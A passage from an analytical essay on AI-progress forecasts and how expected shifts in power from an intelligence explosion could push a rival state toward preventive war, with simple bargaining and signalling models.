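Part of the gap between 2028 and 2050 comes from differing definitions. An AI that replaces programmers might still fall short of what most panellists would call AGI. The wording of a question can shift forecasts even more. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation.

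The LEAP panel also considered how fast AI will progress by 2030. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the average expert expected 23 percent of panellists to say that the world was closest to a rapid scenario, in which AI compresses years of research into days or weeks, and 28 percent to choose a slow scenario, in which AI is useful but not transformative. These are predictions about how other panellists will vote, so they do not mean that experts see a 23 percent chance of rapid progress.

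In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project uses three methods to estimate when an automated coder will arrive. They are based on METR's time horizon, AI companies' revenue and the speedup that AI gives programmers. The methods give similar dates, which the forecasters find somewhat encouraging.

Their simplest calculation shows how sensitive such dates are to the inputs. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes programmers twice as fast and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain beyond normal speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings. He thinks each doubling takes five months, which puts the automated coder about 21 months away. If AI already makes programmers four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff report, and the gain doubles every three and a half months, the automated coder is nine months away. If AI makes them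 just 4 percent faster, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, it is almost four years away even if the gain keeps doubling every five months.

These forecasts also assume that progress is as fast as technically feasible. A rival deciding whether to attack would have to consider whether the leading state might slow down on its own.

### From forecasts to an expected shift

Takeoff speed is even less certain than the date. In 38 percent of simulations from the 2025 AI Futures Project model, better research judgement alone is enough to make progress accelerate, but in the median case each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on dates.

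Lifland's estimates provide a rough example of how such a forecast affects the bargain. Suppose a takeoff shorter than a year shifts power by 45 points, one lasting between one and three years shifts it by 25, and a slower one shifts it by 5. These shifts are illustrative. His probabilities then give an average of

0.3 × 45 + 0.3 × 25 + 0.4 × 5 = 23 points.

The model itself gives a 26 percent chance of a takeoff in under a year and a 43 percent chance of one in under three years, which implies an average shift in power of about 19 points. Lifland expects faster takeoffs than the model does because the model leaves out the automation of chip research and the wider economy. Either average shift would be large enough to break the bargain if war destroyed a twentieth of the stakes, but not if it destroyed a fifth.

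Both averages apply only once an automated coder exists, so a government that doubts one will arrive soon would expect a smaller shift. The August update also made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model, because developers need time to train new systems before they can benefit from better software.

Forecasters can also fall on opposite sides of the threshold. In a survey by METR (2025), the median expert gave a threefold acceleration in AI progress by 2029 a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave it 8 percent. If that acceleration meant a 60-point shift, the average shift would be 12 points on the expert's forecast and about 5 on the superforecaster's. With a threshold of 9 points, only the expert's forecast would rule out peace. The survey covered just eight experts and ten superforecasters, so it shows that informed people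 disagree but is too small to show how opinion divides.

### Doubts about what the leader would do

A rival also has to judge how the leader would use its power. Patell and Guest focus on trampling, their term for the United States using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. In their formal appendix, they assume that the United States will get this advantage and model only the rival's doubts about American intentions.

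The model has three steps:

1. The United States, which is either restrained or aggressive, chooses how much to spend on a signal of restraint.
2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, which would cost each side c.
3. If there is no war, the United States gains the advantage and decides whether to use it. Trampling would cost the rival V, which is larger than c, while continued peace costs it nothing.

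In this model, the United States cannot prove its restraint by spending money up front. An aggressive government gains more from avoiding a preventive war than a restrained one does, because it can then dominate its rival. It would therefore match any spending that a restrained government could afford.

A penalty that applies only if the United States breaks its promise will deter even an aggressive government if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from domination. The rival then doesn't need to know whether the government it faces is aggressive. Patell and Guest suggest keeping many American AI chips in a country over which the United States has little control, so that country could seize or destroy them after a breach. The difficulty, again, is making the penalty large enough.

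Intentions can also change with a new president or with the temptation of overwhelming power. If a restrained government turns aggressive with probability q before it gains the advantage, the rival holds back only if

q ≤ c/V.

For example, if the rival would lose 30 percent of what it has in a preventive war and everything if it were trampled, it can accept up to a 30 percent risk of being trampled. If there were a 5 percent chance of such a change each year, the total risk would pass 30 percent after about seven years. This supports Patell and Guest's point that restraint is easier to believe if the rival expects to catch up, because the promise then has to last only until it does.

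Under the same formula, the rival's other doubts could make it more willing to hold back. Suppose it sees a 60 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible and, if so, a 60 percent chance that the United States will get one. It would then put the chance of a US advantage at 36 percent, and would hold back unless it thought the United States more than 83 percent likely to use the advantage for trampling. If it were certain that the United States would get the advantage, that threshold would be 30 percent.

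However, the appendix assumes that the rival loses nothing by staying at peace with a restrained United States, whereas Fearon's declining state fears that it will have to accept worse peace terms later. If each side has an even chance of winning a war today and the war would destroy a fifth of the stakes, the rival needs about 37.5 percent of all later benefits to prefer peace, even if it receives all of the next year's benefits. A promise not to trample the rival guarantees it much less than that share.

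### What governments appear to believe

Rendall and colleagues argue that policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they lack concrete evidence of it. This may make preventive war less likely for now, but it may also lead states to underestimate the risk of losing control of AI.

Evidence about what American officials believe about takeoff is mixed. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. President Trump has since said that whoever wins AI wins, though he could mean markets and prestige as much as military power. Rodriguez and Cox say that Vice President Vance has read *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which superintelligence leads to catastrophe, but this does not show that he expects it to come true. The government has also repeatedly loosened its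 controls on chip exports, for instance by letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. It would have little reason to do this if it were convinced that a small lead would soon become decisive.

China's behaviour does not suggest great alarm either. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that American companies and other US-associated groups created almost all of the narrative that China is trying to do so. *AI 2027* had predicted that by mid-2026 the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects and prioritise acquiring computing power. The AI Futures Project concedes that this does not seem to have happened, but notes that its forecasters are not experts on China.

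Patell and Guest cite evidence that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as part of American state power after its AlphaGo program mastered the board game Go. If Chinese officials still reason this way, they may count every advance by an American company as a gain for the US government, even if the government could not easily use it.

All of this is weak evidence, because public statements and visible policies can differ from what officials believe. A seriously worried government might hide its alarm while it prepared a secret programme or an attack.

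Beliefs could also change quickly. If Chinese officials thought a 60-point shift 5 percent likely, the expected shift would be 3 points. If a visible acceleration raised their estimate to 60 percent, the expected shift would be 36 points, enough to break a deal even if war would destroy a fifth of the stakes. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be especially likely to risk nuclear war once its rival's AI was evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion. By then, the two governments might have only weeks or months to negotiate.
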